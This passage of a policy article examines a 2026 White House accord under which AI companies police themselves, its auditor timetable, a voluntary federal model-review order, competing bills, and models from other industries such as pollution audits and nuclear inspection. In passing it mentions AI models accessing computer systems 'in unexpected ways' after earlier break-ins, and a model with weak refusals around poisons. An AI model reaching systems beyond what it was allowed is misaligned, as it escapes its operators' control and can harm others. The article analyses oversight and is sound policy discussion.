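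Trump called the accord "morally binding". As Outlook India explains, a company that breaks it may face political pressure and bad publicity, but the accord creates no fine or offence and gives the government no new power to block a model. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

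The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

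Under this timetable, companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors might help improve the standards, but then they would be checking rules they had helped write. The December statement also describes the planned controls more narrowly than the accord does. According to the wording quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the controls cover areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity" and are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". This description fits the break-ins of the previous summer much better than it fits a customer asking a properly working model how to make a poison.

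### The argument for self-policing

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Trump why technology executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Others argue more persuasively that developers know more about their models than officials do, and that a detailed technical rule may be out of date before it takes effect. The National Law Review therefore sees some merit in asking companies to prove that their controls work, without telling them which controls to use. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in capability.

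The administration's allies also argue that regulation would help China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that if Congress "hyper-regulated" AI, "we'll lose the race to China", according to The New Indian Express's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*.

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Warner used a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, did. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much power and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. He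 is working on his own bill about catastrophic risks, so he was objecting to Warner's design rather than to legislation in general.

Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he had compared AI with aircraft and cars, saying that nobody would use either without "some level of outside safety reviews". He also said that setting a slower pace would not stop innovation, and wanted the United States to work with China and other countries on safety. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman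 Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

The China argument is weak against compulsory audits because the companies have already agreed to hire auditors, and an audit takes about as long whether or not a law requires it. The argument is stronger against Warner's 45 days, since the leading American models are only a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones. But some developers have also accepted compulsory review in principle. In June, OpenAI's recommendations to Congress included mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

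### A government test that companies can decline

Trump had already signed an executive order on June 2 asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause in the order ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

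Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for review, while technology companies wanted 14. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) cites reporting that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks each phoned Trump in the hours before he was due to sign that draft in May, arguing that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies down. OpenAI had supported the longer version. Two of the people who helped weaken this voluntary check signed the next one four months later, which is a reason to watch how they carry it out.

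The order focuses on hacking. Federal agencies use classified benchmarks of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide whether the order covers it, so a model that is excellent at designing toxic molecules but poor at hacking might not be covered.

Keeping benchmarks secret stops developers from training a model to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the government was still keeping its rules for frontier models private, which annoyed smaller developers. In Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that an opaque process could let an administration use security as a pretext for blocking a model it disliked.

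Ten days after signing the order, the government used export law against Anthropic's Fable 5, which it had reportedly tested and approved. Anthropic therefore could not rely on having passed the review, and officials who were still worried had to find another law to act on. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the order offers no safe harbour, or legal protection, for companies that take part. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for other industries, so it has an interest in promoting them, but it still considers voluntary review insufficient. It argues that accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare companies' actions with their promises.

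### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs access to whatever might reveal a problem. SecureBio could find the weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI had given it access with other safeguards switched off. To judge whether a company ignored a warning, an auditor would also need internal test results and messages.

The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic come from SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. According to the technology journalist Johnson, they have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. Working inside the company, they can notice things that a visitor wouldn't know to ask about. But they may also come to see its problems as its employees do, and they presumably stay only as long as Anthropic wants them.

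Good access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who reported their pollution to the regulator. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system at some of the factories, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other people repeated some of their measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

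AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund that chooses their auditors. But the factories in Gujarat had a legal limit to meet and a regulator who read the reports. The experiment is therefore evidence that better audits help when there is a law, but it didn't test whether audits can replace one.

The legal limit also gave Gujarat's auditors a standard. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that, under the accord, the companies will meet to set standards themselves. Without an outside standard, an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own safety framework even if the framework is weak. Certification under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had the same limitation.

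An auditor must also be free to report what it finds. If the details could help an attacker, the auditor could publish only its verdict and send the rest to a government body. If the company can edit the verdict or keep it private, a critical report may never reach anyone willing to act on it.

Finally, a bad report has to cost the company something. Suppose a company would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before fixing a problem, and there is a 20% chance that an audit will expose the decision. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to make the early release unprofitable on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small. The European Union's maximum of 3% of turnover would exceed $2.5 billion only for a company with annual sales above about $83 billion. Under the accord, the only penalty is the cost of bad publicity, which depends on somebody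 publishing the report.

International promises have the same problems. In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Companies can also choose the promises that suit them. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse.

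### Rules that a company writes and a regulator enforces

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described a stronger arrangement, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes safety rules for its own operations and submits them to a regulator, which can send them back if they are too weak. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and the regulator checks that they do it properly. The head of compliance must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, even though the company wrote it.

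Under this system, OpenAI's chief executive could still overrule the company's safety advisers, but the regulator would find out and could act.

Ayres and Braithwaite expect regulators to start with persuasion and, if a company keeps resisting, move on to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of its licence. They argue that persuasion works better when the company knows the regulator has harsher measures available, but the accord offers only persuasion.

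| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Does a regulator approve them? | Who checks | Legal penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | No | An auditor the company hires | None |
| June executive order | Federal agencies, partly in secret | They are the government's own | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | None |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | No | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | None |
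| California's SB 53 | The companies | No | State officials, mostly from company reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The companies, within duties set by law | Not in advance | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

SB 53 and the EU AI Act come closest because both allow penalties for companies that break their obligations, but neither requires a regulator to approve a company's rules in advance.

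The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, would supply some of what is missing. A Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. This threshold is high, and a model that steadily helped would-be poisoners might not meet it before somebody was hurt.

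Enforced self-regulation gives supporters of self-policing much of what they want, since the people who understand the technology write the rules and can propose changes quickly. Its main weakness is that the regulator must know enough to recognise a lenient rule that looks strict. To counter captured regulators, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to sue. For AI models that can help with weapons, some members of those groups would need security clearance.

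A regulator could approve a separate set of rules for each frontier developer because there are only about a dozen, whereas an industry of thousands would overwhelm it. This approach is much less suitable for firms like Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, where Ekins was both the owner and the person responsible for oversight. A company that small has no compliance department to carry out inspections or report being overruled by the owner.

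### Can anything else supply the penalty?

The accord relies on damage to a company's reputation as its penalty. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, cited by Outlook India, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. That concern puts pressure on the whole industry, but while audits stay private, it does little to reward a careful company over a careless one.

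Customers could make an audit a condition of their contracts. A bank might refuse to buy a model until an auditor had confirmed that it stays within its instructions, but the bank has little reason to ask whether the model refuses to help strangers make poisons. The federal government has reason to care about both questions and is a large customer, so it could require audits without waiting for Congress. Warner has also suggested making safety standards a condition of tax breaks such as bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Companies that spend billions on data centres would have a lot to lose, but Congress would have to pass that change.

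Investors can use existing laws to supply part of the penalty. A listed company risks a fraud case if it tells shareholders that an auditor has approved its controls when it knows this is false. The Federal Trade Commission has also acted against companies for unsupported claims about AI. The accord's board committee may also matter, because directors who have received an auditor's warning can't easily say they didn't know. In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

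However, these laws mainly punish dishonesty and inattention, and a company can be honest and attentive about a dangerous product. Anthropic warned of potential existential risks to humanity in the prospectus for its share offering, according to The New Indian Express. Such a warning helps protect the company from investors who later say it misled them, but securities law compensates shareholders for their losses and does not compensate victims of an attack that used the product.

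An insurer has a more direct interest in preventing harm because it pays when something goes wrong, and it can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and AI has not yet caused a chemical or biological disaster. The damage could also exceed what the developer or its insurer could pay. A company that expects never to be held liable for what its users do has little reason to buy much cover.

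Nuclear power shows how private inspection and insurance can work together. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. The grades are not public, but chief executives at other companies see them, and the industry's shared insurer uses them when setting premiums. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

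Even so, one company resisted for years. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how its inspectors repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then condemned the company's management, and its two top executives left the following year.
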